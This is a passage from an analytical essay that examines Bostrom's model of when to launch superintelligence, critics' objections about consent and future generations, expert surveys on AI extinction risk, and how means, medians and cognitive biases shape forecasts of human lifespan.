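where r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 (the continuous equivalent) and the formula gives 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would save about 2% of people from dying in the launch. But ordinary causes would kill about 2% who would otherwise have lived through it, so there is nothing more to gain by waiting.

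If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far. A person has a 21% chance of dying of something else during the wait, a 15% chance of dying in the launch, and a 64% chance of living to benefit from the new medicine, compared with 50% with an immediate launch. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

Bostrom then changes how much people value future years. The table shows the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk falls by 10% a year. The last column, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the highest acceptable risk when the only choice is to launch now or never. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

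| Assumption | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Threshold, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Extra years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

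A discount rate of 3% makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth only 33 present years, and the 40 years are worth 18. Discounting also favors a longer wait, because an early catastrophe would destroy the years that count most. The wait grows by only two years in the 50% case, but the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44%. Using the 1,400-year figure without discounting therefore assumes that a person cares as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

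If life after the launch is much better than life now, each year of waiting also delays the improvement, which favours an earlier launch. But once life after the launch is good enough, making it a thousand times better barely strengthens the case for launching earlier, because people already care mainly about their chance of reaching it.

The last row allows for people who value their first extra decades more than later ones. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom takes the value of a life to be proportional to its discounted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling that length then raises the value by only 67%, so a person would refuse the coin toss.

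The best wait before launch is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. With a starting risk of 50% and all years counting equally, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, since people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer. It rises to 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but is only 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, because the work is soon done.

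Launching is still dangerous after all of these waits. In the 50% column, the remaining risk at the best time to launch ranges from about 15% to 25%, depending on the row.

In more elaborate versions, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system they can study, then slows down after they solve the easier problems. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for some months or a few years before putting the system into full use. He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. Developers can then launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is better than choosing a date in advance.

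### The death rate during the wait

The constant hazard of 2.5% a year does not distort the simplest model, which uses only the means. It does distort Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait, because real hazards are low for decades and then rise steeply. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the death rate in the model is more than three times the actual rate. Over ten years, 22% of people now alive would die in the model, when the true figure would be about 8%.

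The model overstates the harm of delay, which comes mainly from deaths during the wait. It uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, but the rate among people now alive would rise to around 1% over the next two decades as they aged. With a 1% rate, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to 8%, rather than 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait would be about 17 years instead of 9.4.

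Older and younger people also have conflicting interests, which the average hides. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same formula with hazards from the American life table gives an optimal wait of between two and three years for a man of 80, and more than 25 years for a man of 20. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, ill or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to people who are worse off should launch earlier than his other calculations suggest.

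Bostrom considers the opposing argument that a person who dies after about seventy has had a full life and loses little. On this view, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best waits before launching would be much longer. Bostrom thinks the idea is plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even with these burdens, more than two thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in a study he cites would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

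That is a good reply to anyone who thinks life after seventy is worthless, but people can want a long life without wanting to live for 1,400 years. In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans wanted to reach 91 on average. A 30-year-old who placed no value on the years after 91 could gain only about 20 years from a successful launch, so their now-or-never threshold would be about a third.

### A chance that everyone dies, or the certain death of most people

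Published responses to the paper are mostly essays and online comments, and a reply in an academic journal is hard to find. One reader's objection began with a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that would die in a launch. Under that reading, the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people.

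Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse than this for anyone who cares at all about later generations. The surviving 3%, nearly 250 million people at today's population, could have children and rebuild, but nobody would survive a failed gamble.

Bostrom replied that 97% is the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant such a risk was acceptable. He thought there might also be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. The lottery would also leave some people with far longer lives than others, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

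His reply is correct about life expectancy, because each person has a 3% chance of survival in both cases and so the mean is the same. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole paper, because he writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". That is a judgement about what people should do, and life expectancy alone is not enough to justify it.

### Future generations and consent

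Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work, although he is best known for arguing that they matter enormously. In 2003 he showed that counting everyone who might ever live could justify even a very long delay to new technology, if the delay made extinction less likely.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction a kind of deniability clause that would let Bostrom disown the reckless policies his calculations seem to favour. Bostrom told other critics that he doesn't consider the restricted perspective the right moral view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated view, and thinks philosophers can usefully work out each part separately. He also says in his own paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

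Leaving out future people is reasonable when estimating how long present people will live, but it is a serious omission in advice about when to launch, because many people now alive care about what happens after their own deaths. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, then in the example with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. This would lower the probability of extinction at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

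Bostrom discusses concern for other living people. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

Haggstrom also objects that the paper does not discuss consent. Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, and only they die if it goes wrong. Launching superintelligence would put everybody at risk, including people who had refused. Haggstrom would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He believes most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

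He offers no survey to support this, and existing polls don't settle it. Many Britons told YouGov that they would like to live forever if they could stop ageing, but YouGov didn't ask what risk they would take to do so. But his point about consent doesn't depend on how much risk people would accept. Even if a launch would raise everyone's life expectancy, that wouldn't give a few developers the right to decide for everyone else.

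### Ending ageing without superintelligence

In the simplest model, people who never launch superintelligence have 40 years left and no hope of more. If there is a probability y that medicine will give people now alive the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, the threshold becomes

(1 − y) × 97%

A 25% chance would lower the threshold to 73%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 49%. The surgery comparison would also change, because a patient who might soon be able to take a safe pill has a good reason to postpone a dangerous operation.

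Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could considerably delay the best launch date for superintelligence. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, and they might then wait 50 years to launch. With five years at today's death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, about as many people would die during the wait as now die in nine and a half years.

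Bostrom also calculates what would happen if death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old once AGI existed but before anyone launched it. The best pauses before launch become somewhat longer when he discounts future years by 3%. Since hardly anyone is dying by then, the main reason to launch is impatience for a better life. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the pauses are even longer, especially if the risk is still high.

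Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. Critics found this strange in a paper with detailed scenarios for the progress of safety research. Bostrom replied, without giving an estimate, that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thought this was another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. The same obstacles could delay medicines designed by superintelligence, but his model assumes that the death rate drops on the day superintelligence is launched. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the now-or-never threshold would still be about 96%. But at the model's death rate, 22% of the people who survived the launch would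 die before they could benefit, compared with about 8% at the real death rate.

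## Whether outcomes cluster at the extremes

In the simulation, someone born in 2001 most often either died from AGI or lived to see a cure for ageing. Many people who write about AI believe more generally that anyone alive when transformative technology arrives will either die early in a catastrophe or live far beyond 100. If they are right, the distribution of possible lifespans would have two peaks, with little probability at the ages when most people now die.

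The claim is conditional on the technology arriving, so a person who thinks AGI is a century away can accept the claim and still expect to die at 85. It also concerns the length of life, not how good or bad the future will be. Machines could take over every job and every government while people still died at about 85.

### Bostrom and Karnofsky on humanity's future

The best-known arguments that outcomes cluster at the extremes are about the whole species. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom sorts possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above today's level, and a "posthuman condition" in which technology has radically changed human life. He thinks neither a plateau nor a cycle of collapses is likely to last.

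A plateau at today's level would mean humanity had reached its final state at a time of exceptionally rapid change. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at its recent pace, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. A somewhat higher plateau would be less of a coincidence, but something would still have to stop progress there. Bostrom found no physical law that would. If researchers could divide the work into manageable steps, technical difficulty would only delay progress, not stop it. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years.

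An endless cycle of collapses needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. Each cycle also gives humanity another chance to die out or to advance beyond the point where it can collapse.

Even if humanity is almost certain to leave the plateau eventually, staying on it can be the most likely outcome for anyone now alive. If the chance of leaving is e each year, the chance of still being on the plateau after n years is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.5%, that chance is 74% after 60 years, which is about the remaining life expectancy of a young adult, but it falls to 0.7% after a thousand years and practically zero after ten thousand.

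Bostrom says he is not concerned with timescales. He asks people who doubt that such technologies will come whether they mean never, or only not soon. That is a fair question about the future of humanity, but a person who is 40 now would live just as long whether the technologies took another 60 years to arrive or never came.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a related argument in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He says AI could cause an explosion in productivity this century, after which humanity or its digital descendants might settle the galaxy. A more conservative person might expect this to take 500 years, or even 100,000. On a chart of the galaxy's history, the difference would be smaller than one pixel, so Karnofsky treats the two views as the same. He puts the combined probability of all the reasons settlement might never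 happen above 50%, but thinks it would take strange confidence to call them overwhelmingly likely.

A delay of 500 years would not change Karnofsky's chart, but it would mean everyone now alive dies at an ordinary age. He acknowledges that the conservative view is less urgent for the present generation.

Other writers have since applied his argument to individual lives. They reason that someone born in the early 2000s will probably live to see AGI, and so will see a utopia, a catastrophe or something else extraordinary, such as a war that cuts off the supply of computer chips. They may well be right, but living through extraordinary events need not make a life unusually short or long. Most people who lived through such a war, for example, would still die at about the same age as their parents.

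A society could also meet Bostrom's definition of the posthuman condition without people living longer. The definition requires at least one of several features, and a much longer life expectancy is only one of them. A vast population of minds running on computers would be enough, even if people with bodies still died at 85.

### Catastrophes that most people survive

A future can be terrible for humanity without shortening people's lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between human extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control, and points out that people could lose control without a sudden disaster. If AI systems made all the important decisions but provided food and medical care, people might live as long as they do now, or longer.

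A disaster that humanity survives can also kill most people. Bostrom considers a pandemic that kills 95% of people, and says that humanity could recover. A collapse of civilisation would be, in his words, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". For a person estimating their own lifespan, though, a 95% chance of dying in that pandemic is almost as bad as extinction. A forecast of individual lifespans therefore needs the probability that a given person dies, but most published estimates give the probability of extinction, or of extinction and loss of control combined.

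### Treatments that only slow ageing

The claim about individuals also requires AI to affect nearly every cause of death at once. A catastrophe that killed everyone would do so by definition. Curing cancer alone would add only about three years to life expectancy, so very long lives would require ending ageing.

Medicine might slow ageing without stopping it. The table shows the average age at death for a man of 30 if his risk of dying rose more slowly from then on. The figures are based on a starting risk of 0.09% a year, which doubles every eight years at the present speed of ageing.

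| Speed of ageing after 30 | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| As now | 77 |
| Half | 109 |
| A quarter | 159 |
| A tenth | 262 |
| No further ageing | about 1,140 |

This table includes outcomes between the extremes. A treatment that slowed ageing by 40% to 70% would put the average lifespan at about 100 to 145 years. If scientists found such a treatment and then nothing better, many people would die at ages that the two-peaked view treats as unlikely.

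The best reply is de Grey's argument that a partial treatment gives people time to wait for the next one. A man of 30 whose ageing slowed by half would have 79 years left on average, during which AI could find something better. On this view, hardly anyone would die at 120, because a person healthy enough to reach 120 would usually live to see the next treatment.

This argument is good if progress continues, but it fails if the first treatments use up the easy opportunities and biology then limits further gains. It also applies much more strongly to the young than to the old.

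### Late arrival, slow spread and refusal

The technology must also arrive while a person is still alive, and they must be able to get it and willing to use it. If any of these conditions fails, the person will usually have an ordinary lifespan. A forecast of lifespans with three peaks is therefore more realistic than one with two, with the third peak at about the age when people die now.

The simplest case is that the technology arrives late. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast implies a roughly even chance that AGI comes after 2057, when someone who is 30 today will be about 61. If a widely available cure took another 20 years, that person would be over 80.

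Recent experience is a reason not to rely on a late date. Todd found that over the previous 18 months, the leaders of AI companies were the only forecasters who had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done quite well. But these predictions were about AI, and a cure for ageing also requires experiments on people.

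Even a finished treatment takes time to spread. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will take decades to spread because people and institutions have to change how they work. If a cure took 20 years to reach most patients, about 6% of men who were 30 when it appeared and about 40% of men who were 60 would die during those years, at present American death rates. Similarly, if only the rich could afford the cure, they would live for centuries while everyone else died at the usual ages.

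Some people would refuse life-extending treatment and die at ordinary ages. More than half of the Americans Pew surveyed in 2013 did not want a treatment that would let them live to 120, although people may feel differently at 75 with the treatment available. Others might accept treatment and stop later. If 1% of treated people chose to stop each year and died soon afterwards, they would gain about a century on average rather than a thousand years. Many deaths would then occur between the ages of 150 and 250, in the gap between ordinary lifespans and very long ones.

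These conditions multiply. Suppose a person of 30 gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving in time, and thinks it would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, they see a 50% chance that it ends ageing, an 80% chance that the cure reaches them in time and an 80% chance that they would want it. Their chance of a very long life is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 23%

The person's chance of dying in the catastrophe is 8%, which leaves 69% for everything else. Even if AGI arrives in time, the two extremes together have a probability of only 39%. None of these assumptions is especially pessimistic about technology, but the most likely result is a lifespan much like today's.

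A forecast has two dominant peaks only if the forecaster is confident at nearly every step. The simulation reflects that confidence, with an 80% chance of a cure and no allowance for unequal access. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would solve the problem of access as easily as the biology could reasonably accept those assumptions, and for that person the steps are not really separate.

A blog post by jachiam describes a disagreement that may underlie this one. Some people think the effects of AGI will resemble those in a chaotic system, where tiny initial changes have enormous consequences, so a few decisions in a short period will either save everything or lose everything. Others think the effects will be closer to those in statistical mechanics, where one molecule's path makes no difference to the pressure of a gas because the movements of many molecules average out. If the many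 laboratories, regulators, hospitals and patients involved in medicine offset one another similarly, moderate outcomes are much more likely.

### What AI researchers believe

Surveys of AI researchers address lifespan only indirectly, through questions about how good or bad the outcome will be. An early example, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts gave about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. *How much should we value life?* (Zerner, 2021) quotes the average answers from a summary of the survey: 52% for good or extremely good, 17% for neutral and 31% for bad or extremely bad.

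The finding of only 17% in the middle is weaker evidence for clustering than it seems, because the other two categories include outcomes that are merely good or merely bad. A future with cheap energy, less disease and a life expectancy of 95 would count as good, and one with mass unemployment would count as bad. Lifespans would not cluster near zero or 1,000 years in either future.

An average over many people also cannot show whether each of them holds a two-peaked view. Suppose three of ten experts are certain AI will kill everyone and the other seven are certain it will cure ageing. The average probabilities are 30% and 70%, although none of these experts thinks both outcomes are possible. The averages would be the same if all ten experts gave those two probabilities.

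*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which gives some evidence about individuals' forecasts. Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. This group made up about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Many researchers therefore see both extremes as possible. But 5% is a small share of the probability, and someone who gives 5% to each extreme leaves 90% for outcomes in between.

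Researchers also disagree. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio reports that, of 1,489 researchers, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% at least a 25% chance, to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, while the highest were 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The early peak in a researcher's lifespan distribution is almost absent if they put the chance at 1%, and is the largest feature if they put it at 50%.

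AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys, so researchers can compare the answers over time. The median for the worst outcomes doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. But respondents worry more about less deadly problems. According to Portfolio, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information in the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

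Estimates by prominent individuals are higher, partly because their conditions differ. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down. Under Williams's estimate, a young person's median remaining life is less than three years, while Hubinger's hardly changes the median.

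People who speak publicly about a danger, or attend events about it, are not a random sample. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that scholars who think the threats to humanity are severe may be more likely to write books about them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave extinction or severe loss of power an average probability of 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Some of the gap comes from differences in wording and from timing, since the audience answered more than two years after the researchers.

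A reader of Hanania's article argued that an AI strong enough to cure all diseases would probably also be strong enough to kill everyone, and that much of the remaining probability is on futures where AI never becomes superhuman. The likely outcomes are then that "either we die or not much changes". If that is right, the distribution still has two peaks, but they are at an early death and at about 85, with no large chance of a very long life to offset the risk of an early death.

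Direct forecasts of lifespan give even less support to clustering. The experts who expected American life expectancy to be 95 in 2100 after rapid AI progress chose a number in the middle. An expert who gave a 10% chance to a life expectancy of 1,000 and a 90% chance to one of 90 would have a mean forecast of 181. The experts must either have thought a long-lived future very unlikely or have reported the outcome they found most plausible rather than the mean. Their forecast also gives little evidence about the early peak, because a person who expects no survivors has no life expectancy to report.

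### Interest rates as a test

Financial markets might reveal how much weight investors put on the extremes. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that expecting either extreme should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer or dead in thirty years, and with fewer savers, borrowers must offer higher rates. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% at the time, so the economists inferred that investors overall did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

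A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, no catastrophe risk, growth of 2% and γ at 1, r is 3%. Raising growth alone to 10% would increase r to 11%, and raising catastrophe risk alone to 5% a year would increase it to 8%.

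Few investors are that sure of either outcome, and uncertainty shrinks the effect. Suppose savers think there is a 20% chance that everyone will be dead in thirty years, a 30% chance that they will be ten times as rich as they would otherwise be, and a 50% chance that AI changes nothing. A dollar paid in thirty years is worthless to them in the first case and, if γ is 1, worth a tenth as much as usual in the second. On average it is worth 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 53% of its usual value. To compensate, savers would need an annual interest rate about 2.1 percentage points higher.

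An effect of that size should be visible in the market. But a 20% chance of catastrophe, with no chance of riches, would add only 0.7 percentage points to interest rates, and other influences on rates could easily hide that. The test is therefore much better at detecting a confident belief in rapid change than a moderate worry about extinction.

Critics of the argument doubt that investors have thought hard about AI. An investor who thinks the market is wrong may also have to wait decades to profit, like the Manifold traders who bet on a 150-year life. Others point out that AI could give people reasons to save more. For example, someone who expects to lose their job to a machine might want to own shares before that happens.

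Longer lives could push interest rates down, because a person who expects to live another 1,000 years has far more years to pay for and should save more unless they also expect to become rich. The formula gives high rates in the good scenario because incomes rise quickly, not because people stop dying. A rise in rates would not prove that investors expect extreme outcomes, since heavy government borrowing or a boom in building data centres could have the same effect.

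### Means, medians and tiny chances

When lifespans do have separate peaks, a single average can describe a life that nobody will have. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of living 10 more years, a 50% chance of living 45 more, and a 30% chance of joining a group that lives another 1,400 years on average. The mean is

0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 45 + 0.3 × 1,400 ≈ 445 years

The median is 45 years. Long lives contribute 420 of the 445 years in the mean, although the person has only a 30% chance of getting one. The table varies the probabilities and keeps the lifespans fixed.

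| 10 more years | 45 more years | 1,400 on average | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 445 | 45 |
| 55% | 15% | 30% | 432 | 10 |
| 20% | 79% | 1% | 52 | 45 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 851 | about 255 |

Neither the mean nor the median is enough without the probabilities of the outcomes. The first two rows have almost equal means, but in the second the person will probably be dead within ten years. From the first row to the third, the chance of a long life almost disappears, yet the median stays the same.

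The mean also depends on how long a very long life would be, which nobody knows. Zerner multiplied a 90% chance of living to see superintelligence by a 60% chance that it turns out well and by a lifespan of 100,000 years, and got an expected 54,000 years. The 60% came from Müller and Bostrom's survey. Zerner dropped the neutral answers, which excluded middle outcomes from the calculation, then divided the good answers by the good and bad ones combined and rounded down.

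Zerner then tried more pessimistic numbers, 10% for each probability and a lifespan of 10,000 years, and got 100 years. The two results differ by a factor of 540, and no existing evidence could show which is more accurate. By Zerner's estimate, the risk of dying while driving costs about $250 a year for someone who expects to live another 50 years. For someone who expects 10,000, it costs about $25,000 a year, enough that a person who took the figure seriously would probably stop driving.

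One person who answered an online question about life expectancy went much further, estimating about a billion years from a 10% chance of living ten billion years and a 90% chance of dying within a thousand. The mean then depends almost entirely on the probability of the longer lifespan. Even a one-in-a-million chance of living ten billion years adds 10,000 years to life expectancy, more than a hundred times an ordinary lifespan. The chance would have to be below about one in 220 million to add less than 45 years, and nobody can estimate the probability of such an event that precisely.

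Another answer was infinity, because a 1% chance that a friendly superintelligence makes people immortal and also finds a way to survive the end of the universe would make the mean lifespan infinite, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases. The person who gave this answer thought the median would be infinite too, but another reader pointed out that the median is finite unless the chance of living forever is at least one half.

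Mean lifespan can be infinite even if everybody eventually dies. Suppose that everyone lives to 100, and that the chance of living to any later age n is 100/n. Half of people would then live past 200, a tenth past 1,000 and one in a million past 100 million. The median lifespan would be 200 years, but the mean would be infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly with age. Bostrom similarly suggested that civilisation's yearly risk of extinction might fall sharply after it had survived superintelligence and settled other planets.

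People's choices suggest that they do not think in terms of mean lifespan. One online writer believed that AI would more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, but put their own expected lifespan in the billions of years. The writer would still be very scared to press a button that carried a 60% chance of death and a 15% chance of billions of years in a utopia. Judged by mean lifespan, pressing the button is overwhelmingly better, even though the median outcome is immediate death.

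Forecasters should therefore publish each scenario's probability and typical lifespan, along with the median across all scenarios. For the first row of the table, they would report a 20% chance of death within about ten years, a 50% chance of an ordinary lifespan, a 30% chance of a life that ends only by accident or violence, and a median of 45 years. Readers could then identify an assumption they dispute, such as the 30%, and recalculate with their own number, which they could not do from "445 years" alone.

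Narayanan and Kapoor raise a serious objection to these probabilities. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated model or method supports any of them, and that publishing them makes vague intuitions look falsely rigorous. This is a good reason to give ranges and reasons with the numbers, and an even better reason to avoid the mean, because calculating it involves multiplying one guess by another.

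The median is less sensitive than the mean to the guessed probabilities. If the chance of an early death is anywhere between 1% and 25%, and the chance of a very long life is anywhere between 10% and 30%, the median in the example stays at 45 years while the mean ranges from about 172 to 451. The median jumps when the chance of either extreme approaches 50%, as in the last row of the table, so it cannot replace the list of scenarios. Someone planning a pension needs the list anyway, because their plan depends on the chance of still being alive at 95.

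## Why people expect slow change, and when they are right

Most forecasts of lifespan start from recent death rates and adjust them. Statistical offices extend the recent fall in death rates, and survey respondents predict ages close to today's life expectancy. To forecast life expectancy in 2122, several professional forecasters on Metaculus added 10 to 25 years to the UN's projection for 2100. Bostrom and the 2023 simulation also start from ordinary death rates, but they stop using them when superintelligence or a cure for ageing arrives.

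Zerner uses both methods in *How much should we value life?* He starts with a current lifespan of 85 years and adds 15 for a 30-year-old because he expects medicine to improve. He then raises the total to 150 in case progress speeds up. For anyone who lives to see superintelligence, he instead uses 100,000 years.

Starting from a familiar figure is sensible unless people adjust it too little. Psychologists and economists have found several reasons why people might adjust too little, but they have mostly studied these reasons in other settings.

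### Anchoring on a familiar number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known experiment on anchoring. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median answer of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

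People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median answer was 512. Another group's median was 2,250 when the same numbers were in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

The anchoring effect replicates well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a later anchoring experiment as part of a project with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Participants estimated the height of Mount Everest, which is about 29,000 feet. On average, those who first read that it is more than 2,000 feet high estimated 11,800 feet, while those who first read that it is less than 45,500 feet high estimated 34,500.

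*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds that high and low anchors move average answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to be accurate, so the wheel-of-fortune experiment is not the best evidence for anchoring. Today's life expectancy is relevant to how long people will live in the future, so people are more likely to rely on it, and it is harder to say that they are wrong to do so.

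A surprising forecast may not change people's expectations much. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, people changed their first estimates by 21% on average after seeing another number, called an anchor. They moved roughly halfway towards moderately distant anchors, but an anchor 80% away from their first estimate had no clearly larger effect than one 60% away. By analogy, someone who expects to live to 80 might react to a forecast of 1,000 years much as they would to one of 130 years.

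None of these experiments concerned lifespans. Researchers could test lifespan forecasts directly by asking half the respondents whether they expect to live past 70 and the other half whether they expect to live past 130, then asking everyone at what age they expect to die.

The form of a question can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people gave a high value that the true figure had only a 10% chance of exceeding, or a low value that it had only a 10% chance of falling below. A second group saw those values and judged the chance to be about 25%. When a survey asks for the chance of living to 120, some answers may be too high because people start from even odds. Asking for the age they have a 10% chance of reaching would probably produce answers too close to their best guess of their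 lifespan.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years, and asked them to predict its value in 1979. The index nearly tripled each year, so it would reach about 22,000 if that growth continued. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half that.

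Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe these errors with a simple model. If the true yearly growth factor is e^b, people behave as if it were

α · e^(βb)

where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so the index really grows by a factor of 2.7 each year. With β at 0.2, people would use a factor of only 1.22 and predict about 400 for 1979.

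Education doesn't remove the error. The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and knew about the bias, but they still vastly underestimated the effect of slowing a fast-growing process. They did somewhat better when the question gave doubling times instead of growth rates.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is a poor explanation for low forecasts of lifespan, because death rates fall exponentially. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports much smaller errors for falling series than for rising ones. Someone who extended a 1% annual fall as a straight line would be slightly too optimistic, expecting death rates to halve in 50 years when they would fall by about 40%.

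Record life expectancy has risen in nearly a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found their linear extrapolations precise and largely unbiased. But people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth could affect what they expect from AI, whose abilities have grown exponentially on some measures. Cautious forecasts can be reasonable even for AI, because most exponential growth eventually levels off.

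### Experience and imagination

People also form expectations from events they have lived through. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel studied this with household surveys. In *Depression Babies* (2011), they found that Americans who had experienced low stock returns took fewer financial risks and were less likely to own shares. In *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2016), they found that people's inflation forecasts depended on the inflation they had lived through. Young people reacted more to recent inflation, because the last five years make up a sixth of a 30-year-old's life but only a twelfth of a 60-year-old's.

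The closest evidence about lifespan is that people lower their estimates of how long they will live after a parent dies young. Nobody has lived through a period when life expectancy rose by a year every year, so the theory predicts that few people will expect one. It also predicts that 20-year-olds, who have seen rapid progress in AI for much of their lives, will expect more radical change than 70-year-olds do, which a survey could test.

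Events that are hard to picture may seem less likely than they are. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study that asked people how many different committees of two or eight members they could form from a group of ten. The median answer was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 in both cases, because every choice of two people leaves out a group of eight, but committees of two are easier to imagine.

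People may underestimate the chance of a 1,000-year life because they cannot picture one, while films about killer robots might lead them to overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Zerner predicts that many readers will dismiss his conclusion as wacky, but he offers this only as a remark, and experiments on whether people reject long lifespans because they sound absurd are hard to find. He says he is not ready to take the idea of an infinite lifespan seriously himself.

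### The case for expecting slow change

Dismissing strange predictions is usually a good policy, because most of them turn out to be wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed predictions 284 experts made over about two decades. Simple rules, such as assuming the present rate of change would continue, did better than the experts on average.

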